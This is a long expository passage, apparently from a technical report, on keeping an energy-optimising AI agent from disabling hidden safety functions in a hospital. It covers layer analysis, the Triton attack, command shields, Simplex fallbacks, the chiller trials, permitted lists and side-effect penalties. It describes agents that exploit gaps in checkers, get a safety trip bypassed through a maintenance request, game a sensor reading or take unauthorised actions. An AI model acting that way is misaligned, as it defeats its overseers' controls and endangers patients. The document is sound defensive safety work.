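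#### No layer at all

LOPA takes its scenarios from the hazard analysis. If that analysis missed the alarm relay, the LOPA has no row for it, so the relay has no protection layer and there are no probabilities to multiply. Suppose the hospital has analysed 20 scenarios and reduced each to 0.0001 accidents a year, for a total of 0.002. If the agent pauses the relay during a serious patient alarm only once in ten years, the missing scenario adds 0.1 accidents a year, 50 times as much as all the others combined. More trips on the isolation room would not reduce that risk.

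A team can also find the scenario but misjudge the harm. According to Bridges and colleagues, few analysts would have predicted the explosion at Buncefield, because most would have expected petrol in the open to burn in a pool. Those analysts would have thought that some of the layers now considered necessary were excessive.

Independent layers work well against unknown causes, provided that somebody knows about the function. A relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of what raised the pressure. The hospital's trip also measures the pressure itself, so it will act no matter how the agent reversed the leak.

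### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers moved from the ordinary computer networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East into its safety instrumented system. They gained remote control of the system, which would have let them stop it from shutting the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the attack, which the US government attributes to a Russian state research institute.

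The attackers failed because their malicious software had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and brought the plant to a safe state, and investigators discovered the intruders while looking into the shutdown. It was the first known attack designed to let a plant run in a condition that could kill people.

The safety system had its own controllers, and a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would have given it a very low probability of failure on demand (PFD). That figure would have covered random equipment failures but not deliberate sabotage by someone who could reach the system. A safety system is not independent of the plant's other computers if an outsider can reach its network through them, or if an infrastructure agent can reach it.

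Triton shows what skilled people with hostile intentions can do. An energy agent has no such intentions, but it also doesn't have to break in, because the hospital gives it an account on the building's network. It could disable the safety system just by changing a setting on a device that keeps interrupting its work.

Some of the evidence from Triton supports safety layers, since the controllers' own checks shut the plant down. But the intruders made mistakes, and it would be unwise to count on the next intruder repeating them.

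The FBI recommends that companies always put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and follow strict procedures for the physical keys that allow reprogramming. If other systems need data from the safety system, it should pass through a one-way gateway, hardware that can send but not receive. The hospital's agent could then read whether the trip has acted and adjust its plans, but could send nothing back. Vyas and colleagues similarly want language-model agents in process plants to remain subordinate to interlocks and safety instrumented systems. They also want an explicit boundary between office and plant networks, because somebody could hide instructions in the text the agent reads.

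### The dispute over counting layers

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, rejects the idea that engineers can establish a system's safety by adding up the reliability of its parts. In her view, accidents come from inadequate control of the whole system, including its management, and parts often fail together for reasons that their individual failure rates don't include. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she points to three disasters in which safety layers were in place but failed. In the Macondo oil-well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, flaws in the blowout preventer's design and maintenance defeated its redundancy. The Texas City refinery had alarms and level sensors that didn't work, and a drum too small for the release it had to contain. At Bhopal, poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined many layers at once.

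Bhopal shows how badly multiplying the failure probabilities of safety layers can understate the risk. At least six protections failed to work properly on the night of the accident. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* adds that staff also ignored the temperature and pressure gauges because they believed they were inaccurate. If each of the six protections had been out of action a tenth of the time, independently of the others, the chance of losing them all on the same night would have been one in a million. The plant's poor condition and lack of money explain the failures far better than coincidence does.

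A careful count would have avoided part of this error. *MIC Storage System Hazard Analysis* (Bloch, 2019) applied layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to the Bhopal tank in hindsight. A refrigeration unit could normally be credited with a tenfold reduction in risk, but Bloch gives this one no credit because it needed the circulation pump, whose failure is one of the initiating events. LOPA's independence rule is meant to exclude safeguards with this kind of shared dependency, but analysts can spot a shared pump more easily than a shared budget, because budgets don't appear on plant drawings.

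Leveson and LOPA's originators both object to people who multiply figures from a list without checking that the layers are separate. Bridges and colleagues say they expected companies to use LOPA for perhaps 1 to 5 percent of the scenarios in a hazard analysis, mainly those too confusing for the team to judge, but some companies now use it for every scenario. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a number is worth having at all when part of the risk can't be measured. Engineers who count layers can reply that a hospital has to choose between a second trip and a better alarm anyway, and that it has to explain its choice if it uses a rough number.

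Leveson's argument is stronger for anything an adaptive agent can influence. The probability that a software limit fails is not stable if the agent is searching for ways around it. The hospital should therefore give no credit to any layer the agent can edit, pause or cut power to, and use the arithmetic only for layers outside its reach. Software that checks the agent's commands is a harder case, because it may be out of the agent's reach and still have gaps the agent can find.

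The best argument for counting layers is that a more capable agent doesn't make a physical interlock more likely to fail. A spring that closes a damper has no password, and no message can change what it does. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is based on dust, rust and yearly tests, so the figure remains roughly valid as agents improve. Few other protections against AI have this advantage. An agent that triggers the interlock many times a day will still run into the failure when the interlock breaks, which is another reason to count demands.

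An interlock also depends on people, who can be persuaded to bypass it. Suppose the pressure trip stops the agent's energy savings three times in a week. A language-model agent that can file maintenance requests might sincerely report that the trip appears faulty and ask a technician to bypass it. The request would look like hundreds of others, and the technician would find three trips in the records with no obvious fault in the fans. IEC requires written procedures for every bypass, including how someone will later remove it. The hospital should also require that whoever approves a bypass be responsible for infection control and not for the energy bill.

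## Limits that check each command before it reaches equipment

The pressure trip on the isolation room acts only after the room has lost its negative pressure. A command limit, also called a shield, acts earlier by blocking or replacing unsafe commands before they reach equipment. When the infrastructure agent proposes a command, such as a new fan speed, a separate program called the checker predicts its effect or compares it with a set of rules, and passes it on only if the result is acceptable.

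When a checker rejects a command, it can leave the old setting in place, which helps only if that setting is still safe. It can also substitute the nearest acceptable command, which engineers call projection, ask the agent for another proposal, or hand control to a simpler controller. The checker works only if every command goes through it. If a language-model agent can also log in to a fan's own controller, it can bypass the checker.

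### A temperature limit and a pressure limit

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes slowing the isolation room's exhaust by 20 percent on a hot afternoon without changing the supply. The exhaust would then remove 880 cubic metres of air an hour while the supply brought in 1,000.

Many buildings would have a limit on room temperature, such as 26 °C. The room still gets as much cooled air as before, so the predicted temperature hardly changes and the checker allows the command. Infectious air then leaks into the corridor.

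A limit on room pressure stops the same command. The checker can predict the pressure from the supply and exhaust airflows, and the hospital might require the exhaust to exceed the supply by at least 50 cubic metres an hour.

| Proposed command | Temperature limit | Pressure limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the exhaust by 20 percent | Passes | Blocks (120 too little exhaust) |
| Speed up the supply by 15 percent | Passes | Blocks (50 too little exhaust) |
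| Slow both by 20 percent | Passes if the room stays below 26 °C | Passes (80 more exhaust than supply) |
| Pause the alarm relay | Passes | Passes |

The pressure limit barely reduces the hospital's savings, because the agent can still make its 20 percent cut if it slows both fans together. If the checker used projection on the command in the top row, it would set the exhaust to 1,050, a cut of only 4.5 percent, which would save about 13 percent of the fan's power instead of 49.

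The bottom row shows the main weakness of command limits. A checker guarantees only what its specification covers, and neither specification covers alarms. A team that doesn't know about the isolation room will probably write a temperature limit, because that is what occupants complain about.

### Building a shield from a specification and a model

Equipment that responds slowly needs a check that looks more than one command ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a method that looks as far ahead as necessary. Its example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

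The shield for the tank comes from five steps:

1. Write a safety specification, which lists the conditions that must hold at every moment.
2. Write a simplified model of the process that includes everything the real process might do.
3. Combine them into a game. Each second, the process makes any move the model allows, and the controller responds with a command. The controller loses if the specification is ever broken.
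4. Find the winning states, from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the process does.
5. In operation, allow only commands that are certain to lead to another winning state.

The usual way to do step 4 is by elimination. Let *W*₀ be all the states that meet the specification. Then calculate

*W*ₖ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₖ from which, whatever the process does, some command leads back into *W*ₖ,

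and repeat until no more states drop out.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks commands to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second would raise the level from 93 to 99. A checker that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the level a second later would be at most 99. The tank would then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

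Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks a command only if, according to the model, that command could lead to a violation. The shield therefore restricts the agent no more than the safety guarantee requires.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the inlet pipe can deliver more water than the model assumes, say 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres takes the level to 100.5. The method counts any behaviour outside the model as a success for the controller, so the shield isn't designed to handle it. The shield also needs correct readings of the water level. The model has to be small, because even 30 dampers with ten positions each have 10³⁰ combinations. A shield for the pressure in one room is practical, but one for a whole hospital would have to leave out most of the building.

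### Handing over to a simple controller

The Simplex arrangement, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. A monitor lets the capable controller run the process until it nears an unsafe state, then switches to the simple one. For the isolation room, the simple controller could run the exhaust at full speed and the supply at 90 percent. This setting is easy to verify because the exhaust flow of 1,100 is greater than the supply flow of 900.

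The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for it to recover. If the exhaust's surplus over the supply can shrink by 10 cubic metres an hour every second, and the handover takes five seconds, the monitor has to switch while the surplus is still at least 50 cubic metres an hour.

A drawback is that the simple controller may take over more often than it needs to. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, reduce this by giving the learned controller another chance:

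1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. If the action passes the safety check, it goes to the equipment.
3. If it fails, the safety layer sends back the constraints it violated and asks for a new proposal.
4. If the new proposal also fails, the safety layer uses its own safe action.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the result is always safe, because every action that gets through has either passed the check or come from the safety layer. The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action. It also assumes that the system starts in a state where a safe action exists, and that taking that action always leads to another such state. Finally, it assumes that the conditions under which engineers verified these assumptions still hold. In the hospital, a seized exhaust fan would violate the second assumption, because the simple controller's command to run it at full speed would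 have no effect.

In tests of this second chance, a simulated car's driving software overlooked an obstacle in the car's lane. In 29 of 39 runs, the software changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop, and the car finished its route.

A separate set of simulations tested a different change, which lets the safety layer use the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are. Each arrangement was run ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time under the learned software alone. An older Simplex design and the new one both prevented every crash, though each run ended with the car stopped in the road. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the older design braked so readily that the car finished only one run, while with the new design it finished seven. These simulations assumed that obstacles don't move and sensors don't fail.

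Safety standards normally forbid safety layers from using learned estimates. Bansal and colleagues show that a safety layer can acceptably use a learned estimate if the estimate is independent of the component it guards. They treat errors as faults with fixed probabilities, but an adaptive optimiser's errors may not behave that way. Suppose the hospital's checker allows slower fans when the isolation room is empty, and relies on the agent's own estimate of whether anyone is inside. Every mistaken "empty" then saves power, so training could favour the mistake. The checker should instead use the ward's bed records, which the agent should not be able to edit.

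### Google's cooling system and the chiller trial

The best-known command limits on working equipment are those Google put on its data-centre cooling agent in 2018. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards.

| Stage | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Before a command reaches the plant | Discarding actions the software is unsure about; verifying each command in two places |
| During operation | Monitoring for violations; constant communication between the cloud software and the plant |
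| When something goes wrong | Automatic switch to a neutral state; smooth transfer, so that the switch isn't abrupt; the old control rules as a backup; human override |

In the two-layer verification, the cloud software checked each command against a list of constraints from the data centre's operators, and the local control system checked it again against its own list. The second check still works if the cloud software has a fault. Neither check protects a hidden safety function that is missing from both lists.

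Google also kept the agent within a narrower operating range than it might have, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Savings still rose from 12 to about 30 percent under these restrictions, which Gamble and Gao expected to loosen as the technology matured. They did not report how often the checks rejected a command.

Public information since then has been patchy. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says Google's 2016 claim of up to 40 percent savings is still the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what other sites can achieve. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells cooling control, according to Data Phoenix's *Phaidra whose technology keeps data centers power efficient raised 12m*.

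Google and DeepMind published much more about a later trial in commercial buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, put a similar agent in charge of the chillers at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the agent and the existing controller ran the chillers on alternate days for three months. Energy use was 9 percent lower under the agent at one site and 13 percent lower at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two live field experiments rather than a broad rollout, which seems right.

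Every five minutes the agent went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings, all within 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measured quantities, such as water temperature.
3. The agent discarded any combination that might push a measured quantity past its limit. To be cautious, it added the spread of the ten predictions to their average.
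4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy score, and about one time in twenty it tried something less certain.

Only the 59 limits on settings were guaranteed, because the agent could not send a setting outside them. The other 24 depended on the predictions. The agent kept to those most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. If it broke one by too much, or found no permitted combination, the old controller took over automatically and stayed in control until an operator switched the agent back on.

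Writing the limits was hard. Luo and colleagues report that building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was unacceptable but could not list every such situation in advance. The team relaxed some limits because they contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted command, and others because the old controller did things the agent was forbidden to do. These changes were reasonable, but they show how limits tend to get looser over time. The lost savings from an overly tight limit are noticeable within days, while a loose or missing limit may go unnoticed until it hurts someone.

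### Agents that can only propose

A language-model agent can make errors that a cooling controller can't, such as naming a pump that doesn't exist. Vyas and colleagues therefore don't let it execute anything. When a fault occurs, the model proposes a recovery in a structured format, and a separate validator accepts or rejects it. After a fixed number of rejections, a conventional fallback takes over.

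They describe two kinds of validator. A symbolic validator checks whether the equipment exists and whether the plant can move to the proposed state. It takes almost no computation, but it would accept a temperature target that the cooling system is too weak to reach. A simulation is slower but catches that error by trying the action on a model of the plant. For the isolation room, a symbolic check confirms only that fan 12 exists and can run at 80 percent. A simulation could find the leak only if it modeled air pressure.

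Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the model which limit it broke and by how much, because it then finds an acceptable action sooner. This feedback also shows an adaptive agent exactly where the limit is. That is harmless if the limit is set correctly, but if it is slightly too loose, the agent will sooner find an unsafe command that the limit allows.

Another approach is to let the agent choose only among procedures that people have written and tested. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Microsoft, for network equipment in hundreds of data centres. The agents can read information about the equipment but can't change the equipment themselves. To fix a problem, an agent requests one of about 60 set workflows, called playbooks, which have their own limited permissions.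 In eight months there were no unauthorised changes. The system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges, and it wrongly refused 0.3 percent of legitimate operations. The agents regularly tried to use tools they had no permission for, apparently because they hallucinated having access to them.

These are good results for access control, but they don't show whether the authorised playbooks were always the right ones to run. Malik and colleagues also note that their rules match text patterns and so can't express every condition. Such a rule could block any command for a fan whose name starts with "ISO", but it couldn't require the exhaust airflow to exceed the supply airflow.

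Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, give similar advice from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray laboratory near Chicago. They advise against relying on the agent for physical safety and recommend putting the limits, along with a cap on how fast it can send commands, in the equipment's firmware or the agent's tools. They also prefer giving the agent one tool that takes a complete image, rather than separate tools for moving motors and opening shutters, so that it can't do the steps in the wrong order.

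The hospital could write a playbook called "reduce ventilation by 20 percent". The playbook would slow the supply fans, wait for the airflow sensors to confirm the change, and only then slow the exhaust fans. To restore normal airflow, it would speed up the exhaust fans first. The agent decides when to run the playbook but can't change the steps. Little of the savings is lost, because a 20 percent reduction saves 146 kW and leaves the agent only 4 kW to find elsewhere.

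### What changes when the agent adapts

#### Running along the limit

An agent that minimises cost uses up whatever margin its limits allow, so the building tends to operate at the command limit. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) make the same point about heating and cooling, where the cheapest action under a hard limit is on the boundary.

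Small errors in the checker then matter much more. Suppose its prediction of the isolation room's exhaust surplus has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 cubic metres an hour, in either direction, and the agent sends a command every five minutes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, and the agent always goes right to the limit, the leak reverses this often:

| Predicted surplus the checker requires | Commands that reverse the leak | Frequency |
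|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 144 a day |
| 5 | 16 percent | 46 a day |
| 10 | 2.3 percent | 7 a day |
| 15 | 0.13 percent | One every two or three days |
| 20 | 0.003 percent | About three a year |

At the usual surplus of 100, the same checker would almost never be wrong. The hospital should therefore set the limit well short of the point where harm begins. A required surplus of 50 leaves plenty of room for errors of this size.

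In the chiller trial, the water leaving the plant had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by the main sensor. The sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one, and the agent learned that it could set that chiller to 47 °F and the main sensor would read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and the agent did stay within the limit. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have kept the water too warm, and the records would have shown no violation.

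Searching through many options makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 of the agent's 100,000 candidates would break a limit, and the checker catches 99 percent of them. Ten get through. If breaking the limit saves energy, one of those ten may well use the least energy of all the remaining candidates, in which case the agent will choose it. Luo and colleagues' caution about uncertain predictions helps when the ten networks disagree, but not when they all make the same mistake.

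#### Harmful sequences of permitted commands

Suppose the checker's only rule is that no single command may slow a fan by more than 5 percent. If the agent sends two commands that each slow the exhaust fan by 5 percent, the exhaust falls from 1,100 to 1,045 and then to 993, and the leak reverses although the checker approved both steps. A limit on the airflow itself would have stopped the second command.

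The mistake of removing two spare chillers one at a time can also happen in computing. If the hospital runs two copies of the alarm relay, a checker that considers each command separately will approve pausing both.

The shield for the water tank avoids such traps because it works out every possible sequence in advance, but only for the quantities in its model. A checker for a large plant can usually look only a few steps ahead, so it can miss slow effects, such as a server room that takes 20 minutes to overheat.

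#### A model that goes out of date

A model that is accurate when engineers install it can be wrong a year later. Suppose dust in a filter reduces the exhaust's real airflow by 6 percent, and the agent asks for 96 percent of full speed. The checker predicts an airflow of 1,056, which satisfies the required surplus of 50, so it passes the command. The fan actually moves 993, which is less than the supply, and air leaks out of the room. The checker needs a pressure sensor to compare its predictions with what happens, and it should take control away from the agent when the two disagree.

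It also matters where the check's model comes from. In the chiller trial, the networks that predicted violations also predicted energy use, and the team retrained them every day, eventually using only data from the agent's own operation. An error in those networks could therefore distort both the agent's choice of command and the check on that command. The building management system also had safety checks that did not depend on the networks.

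#### Training that relies on the checker

If a shield corrects unsafe commands while the agent is still learning, the agent may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to score a corrected command. Training can penalise the agent for the unsafe command it proposed, or give that command the reward earned by the safe replacement. The penalty discourages unsafe commands but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop proposing them, and the shared reward doesn't discourage them at all. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

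The hospital therefore has to keep the checker even after the agent is no longer new. If a technician turns the checker off for an update, the agent may send a command that the checker has blocked many times before, and the fan will carry it out. The agent has to lose control of the equipment whenever the checker stops working.

The checker's response when it finds no safe command also matters. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it let the agent's original command through unchanged. That was acceptable in a simulation about comfort, but in the isolation room it would remove the protection when it is most needed. Returning automatically to the old controller, as in the chiller trial, is a much better default.

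### Violation rates and lost savings

In the most useful comparison for buildings, Chen and colleagues trained controllers for simulated heating and cooling in three ways. The first used a fixed penalty for discomfort, the second used a penalty that grew while rooms were too uncomfortable, and the third used projection to replace any command that a model predicted would take a room outside its comfort range. Each cell below gives discomfort, then total cost, which also includes energy and carbon, in thousandths per step. Lower is better.

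| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Growing penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 / 92.3 | 21.3 / 93.2 | 0.14 / 61.4 |
| 400,000 | 5.7 / 49.9 | 2.2 / 46.6 | 0.10 / 43.7 |
| 1,200,000 | 10.1 / 48.7 | 0.6 / 37.8 | 0.12 / 40.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 21.2 / 47.1 | 1.6 / 28.0 | 0.13 / 57.2 |

Projection cut discomfort about 150-fold at the start, which would matter a lot to people in a building where the agent was still learning, and kept it low throughout. But its energy and carbon costs got worse with long training, and by the end its total was twice that of the growing penalty. Chen and colleagues haven't found the cause, but they suggest that training may have credited the agent's own command for results that the replacement command produced. The last two rows come from only two runs per method.

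The drawback of a limit looks smaller in their experiments with controllers that calculate each action from a model instead of learning by trial. In 30 training scenarios (six buildings, each in five climates), a weak penalty saved only 3 percent of energy and carbon costs compared with a hard limit, and caused six times the discomfort. In 48 new buildings, the same penalty saved 22 percent, but discomfort rose 76-fold. A stronger penalty matched the hard limit in the training scenarios but caused nearly twice as much discomfort in the new buildings. An operator who wants the same protection in every building should therefore prefer a limit to a penalty. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) also notes that penalties give no hard guarantee at each step. But all of these limits apply to temperature, so none of them would have stopped the isolation room from leaking.

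In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on a simulated power grid after forced line failures. The shield checked each action one step ahead, and if the action would overload a line, the shield replaced it with no action.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak load on a line (1 = its limit) | Commands blocked per run |
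|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Restricted to high-level choices, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time, but lines still went over their limits. This is probably because doing nothing is unsafe when a line is already overloaded, which violates the Simplex assumption that a safe action always exists. Restricting the agent's choices seems to have helped more than blocking its bad ones. These results are tentative because they average only 20 runs and the paper is unfinished, with a note still in it to insert the charts. On a larger grid, the unshielded controller also survived all 200 steps. Malik acknowledges that overloads that build up slowly would require a longer look ahead.

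Engineers can also check a controller before they install it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) reports that a learned controller passed a mathematical safety check with a margin of 2 °C and reduced comfort violations in simulated homes by 67 percent compared with fixed rules. A different controller in the study, which did not go through that check, achieved a 27.6 percent energy saving. The result of such a check no longer applies once the operator retrains the agent, while a separate checker that tests each command stays in place.

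Some limits are simple enough to need no model. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested two controllers in an occupied house and barred both from setting the thermostat below 17 °C. Nothing either controller learned could override this limit. But it applies to the thermostat setting, not the temperature of the house, so the rooms could still get cold if the boiler broke.

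## Giving the agent only resources shown to be free

Priority classes and command limits protect a safety function only after somebody has identified it. A stricter approach lets the infrastructure agent reduce, move or interrupt only the resources on a permitted list. A resource goes on the list only after somebody has shown that no safety function needs it, so equipment that nobody has examined is off limits. Many firewalls work the same way, blocking all traffic that no rule allows.

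### The two rules in the hospital

The hospital's agent has to bring the building down from 1,150 kW to 1,000 kW. With a protected list, it leaves the 50 kW of labelled loads alone and may cut any of the other 1,100 kW, including the isolation room's fans and the alarm relay. Suppose the hospital switches to a permitted list, and after a few months its staff have cleared these cuts:

| Load | Draw (kW) | Open to the agent under a protected list (kW) | Cleared for the permitted list (kW) | What the staff have cleared |
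|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 400 | 400 | 60 | Reports and other jobs that can wait a day |
| Ventilation | 300 | 300 | 24 | A fifth less air in the offices, whose fans draw 50 kW |
| Chillers | 250 | 250 | 16 | Warmer offices |
| Lighting and sockets | 150 | 150 | 10 | Lights in the car park and storerooms |
| Labelled life-safety loads | 50 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Total | 1,150 | 1,100 | 110 | |

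The agent can no longer control the 21 kW that keeps people safe, even though nobody has found out what that power is used for. But the agent can now reduce power use only to 1,040 kW, which is 40 kW above its target.

A permitted list also takes less investigation than a protected list. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 loads, 100 of them support a safety function, and staff who examine one of those 100 overlook its function one time in 20. To write a protected list, they have to examine all 1,000 loads, and they will leave about five safety functions exposed. To write a permitted list, they can stop once they have cleared enough loads for the agent to use. If they have to examine 150 loads to do that, about 15 of those will support a safety function, and staff will wrongly clear 0.75 of them on average. They would probably do better than that, because they would start with loads that are unlikely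 to support a safety function, such as the car-park lights.

Something outside the agent has to enforce the list, because language-model agents often do more than the user asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The agent took an unauthorised action, such as writing to the wrong object, in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) found that coding agents completed over 95 percent of its tasks, but only 37 percent without causing unintended harm. The tasks were chosen to study such harm, so the 37 percent figure does not show how agents would perform in ordinary work. Still, an operator who checks only whether the building reached 1,000 kW would count a harmful run as a success.

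*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one kind of outside enforcement, a program called Progent that gives each of an agent's tool calls only the privileges it needs. The hospital could put a similar program in the gateway between the agent and the building, so that only commands for listed equipment get through.

### Who finds the last 40 kilowatts

If the utility's request is voluntary, the hospital can deliver 110 kW and accept a smaller payment. If the request is compulsory, somebody has to choose among cuts that nobody has shown to be harmless, such as stopping the laundry or sending the office staff home early. Starting the backup generator might avoid a cut, but it uses fuel that the hospital may need later.

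A duty manager who can phone the wards should choose what to cut. The energy manager knows what each cut saves but may not know which patients it affects. The agent can list the options and their savings, and the gateway can release the chosen command after the duty manager confirms it.

There may be very little time to act in an emergency. In Texas, operators at one point had only a few minutes to keep another 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting. The hospital should therefore agree on an order of cuts in advance and practise it. Any extra permission should expire when the emergency ends, or the permitted list will grow with each emergency.

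### How to show that a resource is free

#### Trace what depends on it

To clear a resource for the agent, staff trace everything that uses it. For an office fan, they check which rooms its ducts serve now, because a room marked as an office on the drawing may have become a treatment room. They also look for indirect uses. For example, the office air may cool a cupboard containing the network switch for the nurses' phones.

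For a computing job, staff look for every program that reads its output. Network logs help, but they show only the connections made while logging was on. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists dependency mapping among the main defences against failures that spread from one system to another.

#### Ask the owners of connected systems

Drawings cover only the hospital's property, and often only one department, so somebody has to ask the people outside that area. The wording matters, since some Texas gas companies misunderstood the word "critical" on their form. A better question is "What could you no longer do in a heatwave, a fire or a power cut if this stopped?"

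Silence should keep a resource off the list. In Texas, silence had the opposite effect and left a gas company unprotected.

#### Withdraw it in stages

The last step is to take some of the resource away and watch what happens. A careful test could go like this:

1. Write down what should happen and which result will end the test.
2. Put instruments and people where harm would show first.
3. Reduce the resource by a small amount, such as 5 percent, that somebody can restore within seconds.
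4. Wait through a full cycle of use, including a night shift and a weekend.
5. Restore the resource, confirm that everything has recovered, and only then try a larger cut.

System administrators have a cruder way to check whether a machine is in use, the "scream test", in which they unplug it and wait for somebody to complain. That is fine for an old printer, but in a hospital the test has to stop well before anyone is in danger, so staff would switch off an isolation room's fans only while the room is empty.

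People should choose and run these tests, because an agent that benefits from every successful test could learn to schedule them for quiet nights. Thapa and colleagues also point out that critical infrastructure has to run continuously, which leaves few opportunities for testing.

#### Functions that act only in an emergency

A staged withdrawal can easily miss a function that is dormant until an emergency. Suppose people need some function once every five years on average, and staff withdraw its resource for 30 days. The chance that an emergency happens during the test is

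1 − e^(−30/1,826) ≈ 1.6 percent.

About 98 tests in 100 would therefore find nothing wrong, even if the function would fail whenever somebody needed it. Extending the test to a full year raises the chance of an emergency during the test to only 18 percent. Either test would probably find nothing wrong with switching off the fan that clears smoke from a stairwell.

Staff can improve the test by creating emergency conditions, such as running a ward at the airflow it would need in an outbreak, or shutting down the first chiller on a hot day while the agent's cuts are in force. The test still covers only the emergencies they think of. It can prove that somebody needs a resource, but it can't prove on its own that the resource is free, so a withdrawal test should come after the tracing and the questions.

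### Reserves and rate limits

Some entries on the list will be wrong, so the hospital should also limit how much the agent can take at once and how quickly.

A fixed reserve is an amount of a resource that the agent may never allocate. The hospital might hold back one working chiller and a tenth of its server capacity. A reserve has to be available as fast as an emergency requires. If the alarm relay needs a new server within a minute, capacity that takes ten minutes to start doesn't count as a reserve.

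Reserves can protect functions that nobody has identified if the resource is interchangeable. For example, any spare server can run the alarm relay. But 100 kW of spare electricity doesn't help the isolation room if fan 12 is running too slowly, because the room needs air from that specific fan.

A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. If the agent may cut *r* kilowatts a minute, and it takes *D* minutes for a complaint to reach somebody who can stop the agent, then the agent can cut *r* × *D* kilowatts before anyone reacts. Here is what that means for the 110 kW on the list if *D* is 20 minutes:

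| Limit (kW a minute) | Time to cut 110 kW | Already cut when somebody reacts (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 minutes | 20 |
| 5 | 22 minutes | 100 |
| None | Seconds | 110 |

Grid operators want faster cuts than a slow limit allows. The computing cluster in the London trial shed about 30 percent of its load within 40 seconds, which would be impossible at 1 kW a minute. The hospital could restrict fast cuts to entries that staff have tested at that speed, such as pausing reports.

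A rate limit also works only if harm shows up faster than the agent takes the resource. An infection that spreads through a corridor may take days to produce a symptom, and a limit slow enough to allow for that would be too slow to be useful.

The hospital also needs to limit the total cut, measured from a fixed baseline, or the agent can keep making small cuts indefinitely. Both limits should apply to the resource rather than to each agent, since two agents that are each allowed to take a tenth of the airflow can together take a fifth. Returning a resource should be faster than taking it, although large fans may have to restart one after another to limit the starting current.

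### Penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to build this caution into the agent's objective. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the best-known attempt, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The idea is that important changes affect the ability to do many different things. A robot that breaks a factory's equipment makes it harder to achieve almost any goal that uses the equipment, including goals its designers forgot to mention. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue a range of other goals should therefore avoid a lot of damage that nobody warned it about.

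The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, numbered 1 to *N*, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward the agent could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for an action adds up how much it changes each of these totals:

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

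The agent then maximises its ordinary reward *R* minus a share of the penalty:

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) ÷ SCALE(*s*)

SCALE is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent that expected people to switch it off could stop them without penalty.

#### The original results

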